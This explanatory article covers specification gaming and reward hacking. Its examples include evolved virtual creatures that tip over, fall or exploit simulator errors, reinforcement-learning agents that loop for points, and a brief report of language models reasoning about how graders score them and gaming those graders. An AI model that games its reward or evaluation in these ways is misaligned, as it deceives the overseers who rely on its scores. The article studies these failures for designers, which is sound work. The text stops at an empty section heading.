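# Specification gaming in evolved and learned agents when the measured objective is redefined

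## Fitness functions, rewards and what it means to redefine a measure

Specification gaming is behaviour that scores well on a measure without doing the task the measure was meant to represent. It can occur wherever a computer searches for good designs, control programs or strategies by trying many and favouring those that score highly. Researchers have described it since at least the 1990s, in simulated animals, robots, game-playing programs and software that repairs other software. Much of the machine learning literature calls it reward hacking.

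In a well-known case from 2016, OpenAI researchers trained a program to maximise its score in the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, assuming that a high score would mean finishing the race. The game also gives points for hitting targets along the course. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the boat ended up circling in a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but still scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

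Designers usually respond to a case like this by changing how the computer calculates the score. The task they have in mind stays the same, but the next program sometimes satisfies the new version of the score in another way that nobody intended. Understanding why requires knowing how the score enters the process.

### How a score shapes an evolved or trained agent

An evolutionary algorithm is a program that applies the logic of animal breeding to designs or code. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, compare it to a horse breeder who mates the fastest horses. Doncieux and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary robotics*, lay out the cycle for a robot:

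1. The computer generates a first batch of candidates, usually at random. Each candidate is a piece of code, its genotype, which might list the strengths of the connections in a small neural network that drives the robot's legs.
2. The computer builds the body or controller that the code describes, places it in a real or simulated environment and lets it act for some time.
3. From the resulting behaviour the computer calculates a number, the candidate's fitness. The rule for calculating it is the fitness function.
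4. Candidates with high fitness become parents. Their code passes to the next generation with random changes (mutation) and with pieces swapped between parents (crossover).
5. Scoring starts again, and the cycle repeats until the scores are good enough or the allotted number of trials runs out.

Suppose the aim is to evolve a legged robot that walks steadily, and its fitness is the distance it covers before it falls. In the first generation, nearly every robot collapses on the spot, but a few happen to pitch forward and land half a metre away. Those few become parents because they have the highest fitness. No step in the cycle checks whether a robot walked. Mutation and crossover have no direction of their own, so any direction in the process comes from selection on the fitness score.

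In genetic programming, the genotype is a computer program. In newer versions, a language model proposes edits to the program, replacing random mutation. Some systems have no explicit fitness function. In these, small self-copying programs compete for processor time or memory, and those that copy themselves faster leave more descendants.

Reinforcement learning more often trains one agent than breeds a population. At each step the agent receives an observation, takes an action and gets a number, the reward. The rule that links its observations to its actions is its policy. Dharna and colleagues give the example of a household robot that earns positive reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. Over many attempts the training algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions which tended to lead to more reward become more likely. What it tries to maximise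 is the expected total over a whole attempt,

r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T,

where r₁ is the reward at the first step and r_T the reward at the last. (Many versions give later rewards less weight.) The sum explains the boat. If crossing the finish line were worth 50 points and could happen only once, a target worth one point that the boat could hit a hundred times would be the better choice.

A fitness function typically scores a whole trial once, while a reward function can give feedback at every step. Similar exploits appear under both. An evolutionary algorithm produced a six-legged robot that flipped upside down and moved without using its feet. Some years later, another group removed the rule that ended a trial when a simulated humanoid fell over, and the humanoid dropped to the floor and pushed itself along with its hips. Dharna and colleagues take such resemblances as evidence that the problem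 is not specific to any one algorithm. These two examples are not fully independent, because the humanoid's training combined reinforcement learning with a search for varied gaits, a technique borrowed from evolutionary work. The conclusion is still plausible, because the score is the only information either method receives about what the designer wants.

### The intended task and the measure

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) splits this into two conditions that an experimenter can check: the developers or users did not intend the action, and the action scores highly on an evaluation function. The paper also notes that some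 researchers use "reward hacking" only for exploits that arise during reinforcement learning, while others use it for any exploitation of a score, including after training.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse et al., 2022) gives a stricter definition. It assumes a true reward function and an imperfect proxy, and defines reward hacking as what happens when optimising the proxy leads to poor results on the true function. This makes proofs possible, but it requires a true reward function that could in principle be written out. In most practical cases there is no such function, only a person's judgement that the result is not what they meant.

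We therefore need to distinguish the intended task from the measure. The intended task is what the designer wants done, whether or not it is written down. The measure is the score as the computer actually calculates it. Krakovna and colleagues count the training environment as part of the specification. In one of their examples, a simulated robot that was supposed to walk instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They class this as a misspecified task because the designer had made a wrong assumption about the simulator's physics. On this view, the measure includes any software bug that raises the score, as well as the formula.

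A measure is often a proxy, or stand-in, for a task that is too hard to score directly. In the dungeon-exploration game NetHack, a player wins by fetching an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and returning with it to the surface. A win is easy to detect but so rare that a learning agent would almost never receive any reward, so researchers commonly train agents on the game's running score instead. According to Dharna and colleagues, many high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition stayed on the early levels to kill monsters and made little progress towards the amulet.

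The general pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. When a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Pressure to raise the score favours anything that raises it, including behaviour unrelated to the quality the score used to track.

What counts as gaming is partly a matter of judgement. Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum from unwanted tricks to welcome inventions, and say that they have no objective way to tell the two apart. A researcher who uses a video game only to compare learning algorithms may be pleased when an agent finds a loophole, because the algorithm has worked, but someone who wants a boat to finish a race will not be. Whether a solution is an exploit depends on what was intended, so any account of an exploit has to state the intention.

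### Four things a designer can change

A redefinition is any change to the measure while the intended task stays the same. Since the measure includes more than a formula, there are several places to intervene. Take an invented robot that is supposed to walk across a room:

- The quantity computed: the score used to be the robot's top speed and is now the distance between its start and its finish.
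- The starting or test conditions: the robot used to begin every trial standing in the same corner and now begins lying down at a random spot.
- The simulator: the designer corrects a fault that let the robot's feet pass through the floor.
- The checking code: the program that reads the result from a file used to give full marks to an empty file and now rejects it.

Dharna and colleagues use a coarser division, between revising the agent's reward and modifying the environment, and they call the boundary between the two fuzzy. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, for example, the playing area originally had no edges, so the hiding team used its head start to pick up a wall and run away behind it forever. The designers enclosed the area and added a penalty for leaving it, which changed both the environment and the reward. The teams then developed the kind of strategies the designers had hoped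 for, such as barricades and ramps. Later, the seekers also found a new exploit. They rode on top of boxes to get into the hiders' shelters, because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground.

The other case comes from StarCraft II, a strategy game in which learning agents were supposed to control small armies. The agents learned to leave the zone in which they had control. Outside it, the game's built-in computer player took over, and it was fairly good at winning. The researchers changed the boundary logic so that the built-in player could no longer step in. They could instead have subtracted points whenever it did, but that might not have had the same effect, because agents could still leave the zone and accept the penalty. If the fight is difficult enough to win, doing so may still give the best score.

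Some redefinitions fix the problem at once. Peter Whidden trained an agent to play Pokémon Red and rewarded it for reaching screens that differed from those it had already seen, to encourage it to explore the map. The agent left the first house and then stayed near a patch of animated water and flowers, where the moving pixels kept producing screens that counted as new. Whidden raised the threshold for what counted as new, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map. This is about the easiest case for a designer, because the reward measured the right kind of thing and only one setting had to change.

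### What the new measure selects

Changing the measure changes which candidates become parents. An evolved creature has no information about its fitness function or any change to it. Lehman and colleagues say that evolution lacks the foresight and intentionality of human creativity. Researchers often describe these cases as cheating or outwitting, which can wrongly suggest that a creature notices the new rules and thinks up a response.

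The walking robot makes this concrete. Suppose that random variation has produced three kinds of candidate, with these invented results:

| Candidate | Top speed | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Lunges once and collapses | 3 m/s | 1 m |
| Rolls across the floor | 1 m/s | 8 m |
| Walks | 0.5 m/s | 5 m |

When the measure is top speed, the lunging robots become parents, so the designer switches to distance and the rolling robots become parents instead. Rolling would have scored 8 metres all along and became common only once distance counted, so it was not a response to the switch. If the designer starts again from random candidates, the new generations do not even have ancestors that were scored on the old measure. The same holds when the second exploit looks like a clever answer to the repair, as with simulated creatures that were bred to jump and turned somersaults once height alone no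 longer earned a high score.

Lehman and colleagues observe that exploiting a loophole is often functionally simpler than doing what the designer wanted, which helps explain why the walker tends to lose. Walking requires balance and coordinated legs, while rolling may require little more than a round body. Random variation is therefore likely to produce a roller first, and its descendants can fill the population before a competent walker appears. If a repair removes one easy solution, the search is left to find the next easiest, which may or may not be the intended one.

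The same is true of most agents trained by reinforcement learning. Dharna and colleagues write that the NetHack agents "did not know that this behavior was undesirable". Language models are a partial exception, since Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues report that some write out reasoning about how a grader will score them.

### The Lehman collection and its limits

Most of the older cases are known in detail because of the collection by Lehman and colleagues, which first appeared in 2018 and then in the journal *Artificial Life* in 2020. The organisers sent an open call to mailing lists for digital evolution researchers, received 90 submissions and selected 32 anecdotes, which represent the work of more than 50 people. The contributors had taken part in the work they described, and those whose stories were selected became co-authors. Before that, the stories had mostly circulated by word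 of mouth. Journal articles tend to report only the final, successful experiments, so an exploit that someone found and repaired along the way usually left no trace in print.

The collection's 32 anecdotes fall into four groups: fitness functions that did not capture what the experimenter wanted, evolution that exposed bugs in software or hardware, results that exceeded expectations, and resemblances to living organisms. Not all of the anecdotes concern specification gaming, and the first two groups supply most of the exploits.

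In one anecdote, William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The fitness function was their own well-tested model of the forces between atoms. The algorithm returned very low-energy arrangements in which all the atoms sat at the same point in space. The physicists patched the model to rule this out, but the next run again produced very low energies, this time by violating a different physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration.

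A first-hand account like this is decent evidence that the exploit happened, that it worked as described, and that one repair did not suffice, but it cannot establish how often such things happen. Doncieux and colleagues write that in their field, an outcome seen only once supports no conclusion beyond "it is possible to obtain this result". The collection also gives no rate, because nobody counted the experiments in which the first fitness function worked as planned, and people who answer a call for surprising stories will not send in unsurprising ones. The organisers then chose what they call a "greatest hits" from the submissions. A redefinition that failed also makes a better story than one that worked immediately, so failed repairs are probably more common in the collection than in practice.

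Lehman and colleagues nevertheless write that the number and diversity of their examples suggest that surprise is common in digital evolution. That may well be true, and experienced practitioners are in a position to know, but the claim rests more on their experience than on the 32 cases. Lehman and colleagues propose surveying researchers to measure how often surprises occur, but note that this would still depend on self-reports. The sequel by Dharna and colleagues, which collects 26 anecdotes from across machine learning, 16 of them newly documented, has the same limitation. Measuring a rate requires a different design. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, for example, ran language models repeatedly in eight settings and counted how often the models gamed the score.

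In the collection, Lehman and colleagues also warn about hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was after learning that it happened. Many of the exploits look obvious once explained, and a reader may conclude that the experimenters were careless, so Lehman and colleagues ask for some leeway. The warning also applies to repairs, because a second fitness function can look naive to anyone who has read how it failed, although the person who wrote it had seen only the first failure.

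## Jumping creatures and three ways to measure a jump

Peter Krčah, a computer scientist at Charles University in Prague, tried to evolve simulated creatures that jump as high above the ground as possible. He tried two measures of height in turn, and both gave high scores to some creatures that never jumped. The story comes from the collection by Lehman and colleagues, which Krčah co-authored. The measures are short enough to write down exactly, so we can see where each one fails. Karl Sims, whose work Krčah built on, had described a third measure in 1994 that differs from Krčah's second only in the order of two steps.

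### Krčah's evolutionary system

Krčah's creatures follow a design that Sims introduced. Each has a body of rigid blocks connected by joints, and small neural networks that drive the joints. The body and the networks evolve together, so selection can change a creature's height and shape as well as its movements.

*Modular and Ontogenetic Evolution of Virtual Organisms* (Leibl, 2014) explains how a genotype can describe such a body. The genotype is a graph, a set of nodes connected by arrows. Each node contains the instructions for one kind of block, including its shape, and each arrow describes a joint. The computer starts at one node and follows the arrows, adding a block at each step. If an arrow leads back to an earlier node, the computer builds that block again, up to a set number of times, so a short genotype can produce a long chain of identical segments.

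Krčah (2008), in *Towards Efficient Evolutionary Design of Autonomous Robots*, contributed a method for mating creatures with different bodies. Swapping pieces between such parents at random can replace a leg with something unrelated, so the method gives every new block, joint and neuron a unique number when it first appears. Descendants inherit these numbers, which lets the computer line up corresponding parts before it combines two parents. The algorithm also groups similar creatures into species whose members share their fitness, which keeps one successful design from quickly filling the population.

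He tested the algorithm on walking, swimming, jumping and following a light. For each task he set a winning score and counted how many trials evolution needed to produce a creature that reached it, with a limit of 30,000. The new algorithm reached it about twice as fast as a standard one. This is a reasonable way to compare search algorithms, but it would count a creature that reached the winning score through an exploit as a success unless someone looked at it. Nobody could have looked at every creature, because the experiments took eight months of processor time and the simulation ran about ten times faster than reality, producing several years of simulated movement.

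### From towers to tipping poles

In the first jumping experiments, a creature's fitness was the greatest height that its centre of gravity reached during the trial. If c(t) is the height of the centre of gravity above the ground at time t, then

centre height = max over t of c(t).

Lehman and colleagues report that this produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm off the ground. Occasionally it also produced a tall tower that scored well without moving. The reason is easy to see if the formula is split into two parts:

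centre height = c(0) + (the most that the centre of gravity rises above c(0)).

Only the second part measures jumping. The first depends on the body's build, which also evolves in this system. A uniform tower one metre tall has its centre of gravity halfway up, so it scores 50 cm while standing still. A 15 cm creature would have to jump more than 40 cm to match it.

Many runs produced real jumpers even though towers scored higher, possibly because the runs began with small bodies. In Krčah's tests of different starting populations, evolution failed in 93 percent of runs when the first creatures had four nodes, but in only 3 percent when they had two. For a small body, hopping slightly better and growing slightly taller both raise the score, so a population may settle on hopping before anything like a tower appears. The tests do not show that this happened in the jumping runs.

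Krčah then changed the measure to remove the advantage of standing tall. The computer noted which block was closest to the ground at the start and scored the greatest height that this block reached later. If hᵢ(t) is the height of block i at time t, and k is the block for which hᵢ(0) is smallest, then

foot height = max over t of hₖ(t).

A motionless tower scores zero, since its bottom block never leaves the ground. The redefinition therefore worked against the exploit that had prompted it.

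The next experiments produced some extremely tall creatures whose scores, almost ten times better than before, looked like a great improvement in jumping. If the comparison is with the earlier jumps of about 7 cm, the new scores were a little under 70 cm.

Krčah then watched the creatures move. Each of the high scorers had a few large blocks, resembling a head, on top of a long thin pole. At the start of the trial, the creature kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and began to fall head first. As the head went down, the foot swung up. The computer was tracking the foot block, so it credited the creature with a very high jump.

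The score alone could not have revealed this, because foot height is only the position of one block at one moment. A foot 65 cm above the ground earns the same score whether the rest of the creature is above it, as in a jump, or below it, as in a headstand. The creatures' height was a clue, but a tall creature with long legs might also jump well.

A robot arm later exploited a similar weakness by turning a block upside down to raise its underside. In both cases, the designer used the height of a part that is normally at the bottom as a proxy for the height of the whole object. The proxy works only while the object stays the right way up.

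### When the computer decides which block is lowest

Sims suggested scoring a jump by the greatest height above the ground of the creature's lowest part. His description is one sentence long and does not say when the computer should decide which part is lowest. The natural reading is that it decides again at every moment:

clearance = max over t of [min over i of hᵢ(t)].

At each moment the computer finds the height of the lowest block, and at the end it takes the greatest of those heights, which is the largest gap between the whole creature and the ground. Krčah's foot height instead finds the lowest block once, at the start, and takes the greatest height that block reaches during the trial. Someone could arrive at this measure by reading Sims's sentence differently, but Lehman and colleagues do not say where Krčah's version came from.

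At any moment, the lowest block is no higher than block k, because block k is one of the blocks being compared. So for every possible creature

clearance ≤ foot height.

The two measures are equal if the block that started lowest is still lowest at the top of the jump, but they differ when the creature turns over.

The following table uses invented creatures, not data from Krčah's experiments. The jumper is 15 cm tall, has its centre of gravity halfway up and stays upright during a 7 cm jump. The tower is a uniform column one metre high. The pole is the same height, with a heavy head that puts its centre of gravity 80 cm above its foot. It tips over, and its foot stays on the ground until its head lands, then swings up to 65 cm. That is about nine times the height of the jumper's jump, close to the reported tenfold improvement.

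| Creature | Centre height | Foot height | Clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumper, 15 cm tall | 14.5 cm | 7 cm | 7 cm |
| Motionless tower, 1 m tall | 50 cm | 0 cm | 0 cm |
| Tipping pole, 1 m tall | 80 cm | 65 cm | 0 cm |

Clearance is the only one of the three measures that ranks the jumper first. The pole wins under centre height without tipping, because its heavy head already gives it the highest centre of gravity. Foot height removes the reward for standing tall but adds a large reward for turning over. Clearance gives the pole no reward for turning over, because one end is always on the ground.

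The table also suggests an easy check that Krčah could have run without watching any creatures, which is to compare foot height with clearance. Clearance can never exceed foot height, so a large difference means that some other part of the body was much closer to the ground than the original foot. The difference is zero for the jumper and 65 cm for the pole. A designer who already suspected tipping would probably just use clearance, but recording both measures is also useful when the suspicion is vague.

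### Falling bodies that still score under clearance

The pole's score of zero depends on how it falls. Krčah's creature kicked its foot away at the start, and a fast enough kick lifts the foot while the head is still in the air. For the pole in the table, the kick must spin it faster than about 200 degrees per second. Below that rate, the body falls faster than the rotation lifts the foot.

If the kick sets the pole spinning at one full turn per second, the pole is level after a quarter of a second. By then its centre of gravity has fallen about 31 cm from its starting height of 80 cm, so the whole pole is 49 cm above the ground. That clearance is seven times the jumper's. The scores of Krčah's own creatures would have depended on how fast they turned, which Lehman and colleagues do not report.

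A creature with a heavy body on light legs one metre long could get the same benefit without spinning, by pulling its legs up against its body in a fifth of a second at the start of the trial. Gravity would pull the body down by about 20 cm in that time, so for an instant the lowest part of the creature would be about 80 cm above the ground. It would score more than eleven times as much as the jumper without pushing itself upwards.

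There is a limit to this exploit. A creature's lowest part cannot be above its centre of gravity, so

clearance ≤ centre height.

If a creature never pushes off, neither its centre of gravity nor its clearance can rise above the starting height of its centre of gravity. This limit is higher for taller bodies, so measuring clearance restores some of the advantage that towers had under centre height, but only for bodies that move their feet out of the way as they fall.

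The leg-folding creature is a prediction from the formula. Sims reported that his jumping measure produced a number of simple jumping creatures, though fewer different strategies than his measures for swimming and walking. Evolution may have favored hopping over folding partly because folding takes precise timing and scores only when it is quick, whereas even a weak hop scores something. In *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, Sims also presents a video with outtakes of creatures that found unexpected ways to cheat, so his experiments did produce some exploits.

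Sims's alternative was to average the height of the lowest part over the whole trial, which makes a single fall worth much less. In a ten-second trial, a creature that hopped 7 cm again and again with no pause on the ground would average 4.7 cm. A body on metre-long legs could fall only once, and it would average 3 cm even if it folded its legs instantly. But the value of the fall grows faster than the length of the legs, because a taller body falls both further and for longer. With two-metre legs the average would be 8.5 cm, and the hopper would lose again. A designer who chose the average would probably also want to limit the creatures' height.

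Another option is to keep the formula and change which part of the trial counts. *Genetic Robots*, a hobbyist's account of evolving simulated machines, recommends ignoring the first bit of a machine's life so that it cannot score by doing something simple at the start. The author's first results were tall sticks that fell over. Rewriting the goals "led to just other kinds of cheating", and the author concludes that simple cheats are harmful mainly because they make it hard for more interesting but initially slow machines to compete.

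Ignoring the first two seconds would stop the leg-folder from scoring with an immediate fall, which takes less than half a second. A creature that stood still for two seconds and then fell would still score. It would need some kind of internal timer, which makes it harder to evolve, but the networks that drive these bodies often contain oscillating signals that could serve as one. The change would probably delay the exploit more than prevent it.

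### Measuring the rise of the centre of gravity

All the exploits so far use height that the creature had at the start. An obvious repair is to subtract that height:

rise = max over t of c(t) − c(0).

Here c(0) is the height of the creature's centre of gravity at rest, before it moves. The jumper in the table still scores 7 cm. The tower and the leg-folder score zero, and so does the pole, whose centre of gravity goes down when it tips.

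Rise has a physical justification that the other measures lack. Lifting a body of mass m by a height R takes at least mgR of energy, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. A creature that starts at rest can get this energy only from its muscles, so falling alone cannot produce a positive score. The argument fails if the simulator does not conserve energy, as when some of Sims's creatures exploited a collision error that threw them into the air.

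Muscles can also do this work without a jump. Suppose a creature crouches with its centre of gravity 20 cm above the ground, then stands up and raises it to 80 cm. The rise is 60 cm, more than eight times the jumper's, and the creature's feet have stayed on the ground. Evolution would favour long legs that start folded, and the best creatures might just stand up without jumping.

Requiring some clearance as well would not be enough. The creature could stand up and then quickly pull up its legs, which would lift every part off the ground while its centre of gravity was still well above the starting height. A better repair is to compare the creature's height in the air with the greatest height that it has reached while touching the ground:

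flight rise = (greatest c(t) in the air) − (greatest c(t) while touching the ground).

Standing up now raises the height a jump must exceed. A creature that stands up and folds its legs scores nothing, because its centre of gravity never rises after its feet leave the ground. A tall body that collapses and bounces also scores nothing, unless its muscles carry it above the height it fell from.

Flight rise has no obvious exploit in a simulator with accurate physics and reliable contact detection, but that is weak evidence in its favour. A designer could have said the same about foot height before seeing the tipping pole, and nobody has tested flight rise by evolving thousands of bodies to maximise it. It also relies on the simulator to detect correctly whether the creature is touching the ground, so an error in that code could now affect the score directly.

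### The measure that Krčah finally used

Lehman and colleagues end their account with the somersaulting creatures and do not say how Krčah repaired the measure. Krčah's slides from September 2008 list jumping as one of four fitness functions but give no formula for it. The abstract of his thesis on the algorithm, *Evolutionary development of robotic organisms* (2013), reports better performance on all tested tasks but does not define the tasks.

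So he did choose some measure of jumping and a winning score, and his new algorithm reached that score faster than the old one. These accounts do not show whether the measure was clearance, one of his earlier two, or something else. They also do not show whether the final creatures jumped, so it would be wrong to cite the case as a redefinition that eventually succeeded or as one that never did.

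The abstract of Krčah's later *Evolution and Learning of Virtual Robots* (2016) reports that for certain problems, evolution can avoid settling too early on a mediocre solution if it ignores the original objective and looks for any new behaviour instead. The jumping experiments had a different difficulty, because the tipping pole was an excellent solution to the measure as written rather than a mediocre one that trapped the search.

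### Jumps under other measures

Researchers still score jumping by vertical movement. *Generative Evolutionary Design of Voxel-Based Soft Robots with Provable Optimality* (2026) includes a task called Jumper-v0, in which a simulated soft robot should jump as high as possible on the spot. The reward is

R = 10 · Δp_y − 5 · |Δp_x|,

where Δp_y is the change in the robot's vertical position and Δp_x the change in its horizontal position. This resembles rise, with an added penalty for moving sideways. The penalty would count against a tipping pole, whose weight moves to one side as it falls.

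There is one important difference from rise, which takes the highest point of the trial. If the changes are from one time step to the next and the agent's total is their plain sum, the upward and downward movements cancel:

total = 10 · (final height − starting height) − 5 · (total sideways movement).

A robot that jumps and lands back in its original posture earns no reward for the jump. A robot that stretches upwards and stays there, or is in the air when the trial ends, gets a positive score. If later rewards counted for less, the jump would earn something, because the robot goes up before it comes down. Stretching up early and staying up would still earn more than a jump to the same height. These conclusions follow from the formula under those assumptions, not from observations of the robots.

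A creature can also evolve to jump when nobody is trying to measure jumping. *Increasing Behavioral Complexity for Evolved Virtual Creatures with the ESP Method* (2015) describes creatures that learn skills in sequence, beginning with movement and turning towards a light. To prepare for a later attack skill, one creature had to learn to strike the ground beneath it, and could evolve new muscles to do so. It jumped straight up and landed on the same spot. One creature doesn't show that rewarding a strike reliably produces jumps, and a tall body might also hit the ground hard by falling over. But this creature did what the measure rewarded by jumping, whereas Krčah's pole could raise its foot without jumping.

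## Creatures that fell, twitched and vibrated their way to high scores

Krčah tried to stop tower-like creatures from evolving by rewriting the formula for height. Sims had also encountered tall bodies years earlier, when he evolved creatures to walk, but he kept his formula and changed what happened before scoring began. Some of his other creatures scored well because of errors in the simulated physics. A new formula would have done little to prevent this, so he had to fix the simulator.

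### Walkers that fell over

In 1994 Sims set out to evolve creatures that could travel over land by any means. He scored each one by its average speed along the ground over about ten simulated seconds, ignoring vertical movement. According to Lehman and colleagues, he hoped for limbs or snake-like motion, but the creatures evolved to be tall and rigid. When a trial began they fell over, which turned their height into speed, and some somersaulted to keep moving a little longer.

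A short calculation shows why height paid. Suppose that a uniform pole of height H topples over while its foot stays in place. Its centre of mass starts directly above the foot and ends up H/2 away, so over ten seconds

average speed = (H/2) / 10 = H/20.

A small creature that crawls at 10 cm per second covers one metre in a 10-second trial. A pole two metres tall moves its centre of mass the same distance by falling over once, and any taller pole moves farther than the crawler. If the pole then flips over its head and lands on its other side, its centre of mass moves a total of 1.5 times the pole's height, three times as far as in a single fall.

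Selection could spread such a body quickly. Sims typically used a population of 300, and the best 60 creatures survived each generation. Their offspring filled the other 240 places, and the fittest survivors had the most offspring. He ran each evolution for 50 to 100 generations. In the first few generations, when most random creatures barely moved, a body that fell in a useful direction would have been among the best.

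His remedy was to let every creature do its falling before the trial:

1. The computer builds the creature and places it on the ground in its starting posture.
2. It switches off friction and all muscle forces, so that only gravity, the ground and the joints' own limits act on the body.
3. It runs the simulation until the height of the centre of mass stops decreasing and reaches a stable minimum.
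4. It switches friction and the muscles back on, and only then starts measuring speed.

Switching off the muscles makes the joints limp, so a tower built from several blocks folds up. Switching off friction makes a body that stands like a stepladder, with its legs braced against the floor, slide apart and collapse. It also means that a level floor can only push straight up, so the centre of mass sinks vertically and gains no sideways speed that could carry over into the scored period.

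The formula was unchanged, but a tower that had collapsed in step 3 had no height left to convert into speed. Sims then obtained creatures that walked a bit like lizards, pulled themselves along like inchworms, hopped, or rocked forward by wagging an appendage in the air. The creatures in Sims's video come from many independent simulations, so we can't infer from them how often a single run produced a good walker.

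The remedy may have a gap. A tall block standing squarely on a flat end would stay upright through the settling period, even without friction. If it also had a heavy arm, it could topple itself by swinging the arm once scoring began. Sims does not report such a creature, which would be harder to evolve than a pole that simply falls because it would need both a broad base and a strong arm.

Kriegman, Mohammadi Nasab and colleagues (2019) used the same precaution in *Scalable sim-to-real transfer of soft robot designs*. They let each simulated robot settle under gravity for a quarter of a second before recording its starting position, so that it could not score by falling forward.

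### A contest for a cube

Sims also evolved creatures to compete in pairs for a cube. The two creatures started on opposite sides of it, and after eight simulated seconds the computer measured the shortest distance from any part of each body to the centre of the cube. If these distances are d₁ and d₂, the first creature's fitness is

f₁ = 1 + (d₂ − d₁) / (d₁ + d₂),

and the second creature's fitness is the same with d₁ and d₂ exchanged. Suppose that the first creature finishes 0.5 m from the cube and the second 1.5 m from it. Then f₁ = 1 + 1/2 = 1.5 and f₂ = 0.5. The two scores always add up to 2, and a tie gives each creature 1.

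The formula also rewards a creature for keeping its opponent away from the cube, as Sims intended. If the first creature stays at 0.5 m but pushes the second back to 4.5 m, its score rises from 1.5 to 1.8. When both creatures were touching the cube, Sims gave extra credit to the one that surrounded it more.

Because the distance is measured from the nearest part of the body, a tall creature could score well by falling so that its tip landed on the cube. To guard against this, Sims let each body go limp and settle under gravity before placing it in the arena, much as he had with the walkers. He also put each creature behind an invisible sloping plane that rose from the ground and leaned away from the cube, then moved it forward until it touched both the ground and the plane.

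A short creature fits under the low end of the plane, close to the cube, but a tall one has to start farther back because its top would hit the plane. Sims describes the plane only as diagonal, but suppose that it meets the ground one metre from the cube and rises at 45 degrees away from it. A thin column one metre tall then has to start two metres from the cube, and one three metres tall has to start four metres away. If both fall forward, their tips land one metre from the cube, so the extra height gains nothing. If both had started one metre away, the tip of the shorter one would have landed exactly on the cube.

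A steeper plane sets a creature's start back by less than a metre for each extra metre of height, so tall creatures keep some advantage, while a shallower plane puts them at a disadvantage.

Sims does not say whether he added the plane after watching creatures fall onto the cube or because the walkers had led him to expect it. Even with the plane, some creatures still reached out while falling forward and landed on the cube. But many others crawled, rolled or walked to it, and the overall winner knocked the cube sideways with one arm and caught it with the other.

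### Swimmers that pushed once

For swimming, Sims turned off gravity, simulated water resistance, and based the score on how far the centre of mass travelled per unit of time. He adjusted the formula to use the greatest distance from the starting point, so a creature that swam in circles scored less than one that swam straight. He also gave more weight to speed in the last part of the trial, so one strong push at the start scored less than steady movement.

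To illustrate the weighting, suppose one creature pushes off, glides three metres in the first half of the trial and then stops, while another paddles slowly and covers one metre in each half. If both halves count equally, the first creature wins 3 to 2. If the second half counts three times as much, the paddler wins 4 to 3.

Taylor and Massey rebuilt Sims's system on ordinary PCs in 1999 and 2000, as they describe in *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*. They first scored creatures by how far their centre of mass moved. In water, this tended to select creatures that gave one push and then drifted to a halt. Repeating the push would have raised the score, but in many runs the population got stuck because no easy series of mutations led from one push to several.

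They then weighted the later part of the trial more heavily, as Sims had. This helped somewhat, but one-push creatures still took over fairly often, probably because the weighting can only favour steady swimmers that already exist. If nothing in an early generation moves during the second half, every creature scores zero for that half, and the one with the best single push still wins.

Measuring movement by the centre of mass caused another problem. Some creatures began the trial folded up and then unfolded in one direction, which shifted their centre of mass without any swimming. Taylor and Massey tried alternatives, including the distance covered by whichever body part had moved least. A creature that unfolds while one end stays in place scores almost nothing on that measure.

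They thought a careful enough formula could presumably exclude every unwanted behaviour, but writing one defeated part of the purpose, which was to give the computer a brief description of a task and get a creature back. Simple formulas still sometimes worked, and many of their runs produced convincing snake-like swimmers.

### Free energy from the simulator

Sims's swimmers also exploited a flaw in how the simulator calculated movement, which no choice of distance measure could have removed. Lehman and colleagues report that some of them twitched small body parts very fast and moved through the water at unrealistic speeds.

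A simulator advances in short time steps. Sims at first used Euler's method, the simplest way to do this. If Δt is the length of a step, then

new position = old position + velocity × Δt,
new velocity = old velocity + acceleration × Δt.

The method treats velocity and acceleration as constant during each step, but both change continuously, so each step's result is slightly wrong. The error is tiny for slow movements but adds up for fast ones.

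A weight bouncing on a frictionless spring shows how large the effect can be. Its energy should never change. Under Euler's method, each step multiplies the energy by

1 + (2πf Δt)²,

where f is the number of bounces per second. With steps of a hundredth of a second, a weight that bounces once every two seconds gains about 10 percent in energy during one second of simulated time. A weight that bounces five times per second ends the same second with about 12,000 times the energy it started with. Sims's creatures were more complicated than a weight on a spring, and the water slowed them down, but the example shows why selection favoured fast twitching. The faster a part moved back and forth, the more energy the simulator added.

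Sims's published system uses a more accurate method, which estimates its own error and shortens the time step when the error gets too large. When a creature twitches, the time steps get shorter, which removes most of the benefit of twitching.

Some of the creatures that Sims evolved for jumping exploited a different fault, in the collision code. If a creature knocked the corners of two of its own body parts together in a certain way, the simulator applied a force that threw it into the air. Sims measured the height of the creature's lowest part, but any measure of height would have rewarded this, because the whole creature did leave the simulated ground. After Sims corrected these faults, his later creatures moved consistently with physics. He concluded that evolving creatures will inevitably find any error that leaks energy, and called this an amusing but not very practical way to debug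 a simulator.

Researchers cannot always correct the simulator. Taylor and Massey used a commercial physics engine, the software that calculates forces and collisions, and could not rewrite it. Some of their creatures moved so violently that the engine could no longer find a consistent solution, and the body parts flew off in all directions. Taylor and Massey therefore added checks that counted the engine's warnings, looked for implausibly high speeds, and ended the trial of any creature that exceeded the limits.

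*All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (2026) describes a third approach, for a robotic fish that learned to swim in a simple model of water. Like Sims's water, the model leaves out much of what real fluids do, such as the swirls that a moving tail sheds. It is accurate only for moderate movements. The paper warns that for a learning agent, "anything the model cannot penalize is free reward". The designers therefore let the agent choose only a few settings of a smooth swimming motion, which kept it within the range where the model is accurate. They never put an unrestricted agent on the real fish, so their experiments do not show how badly it would have done.

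### Soft robots that shrank

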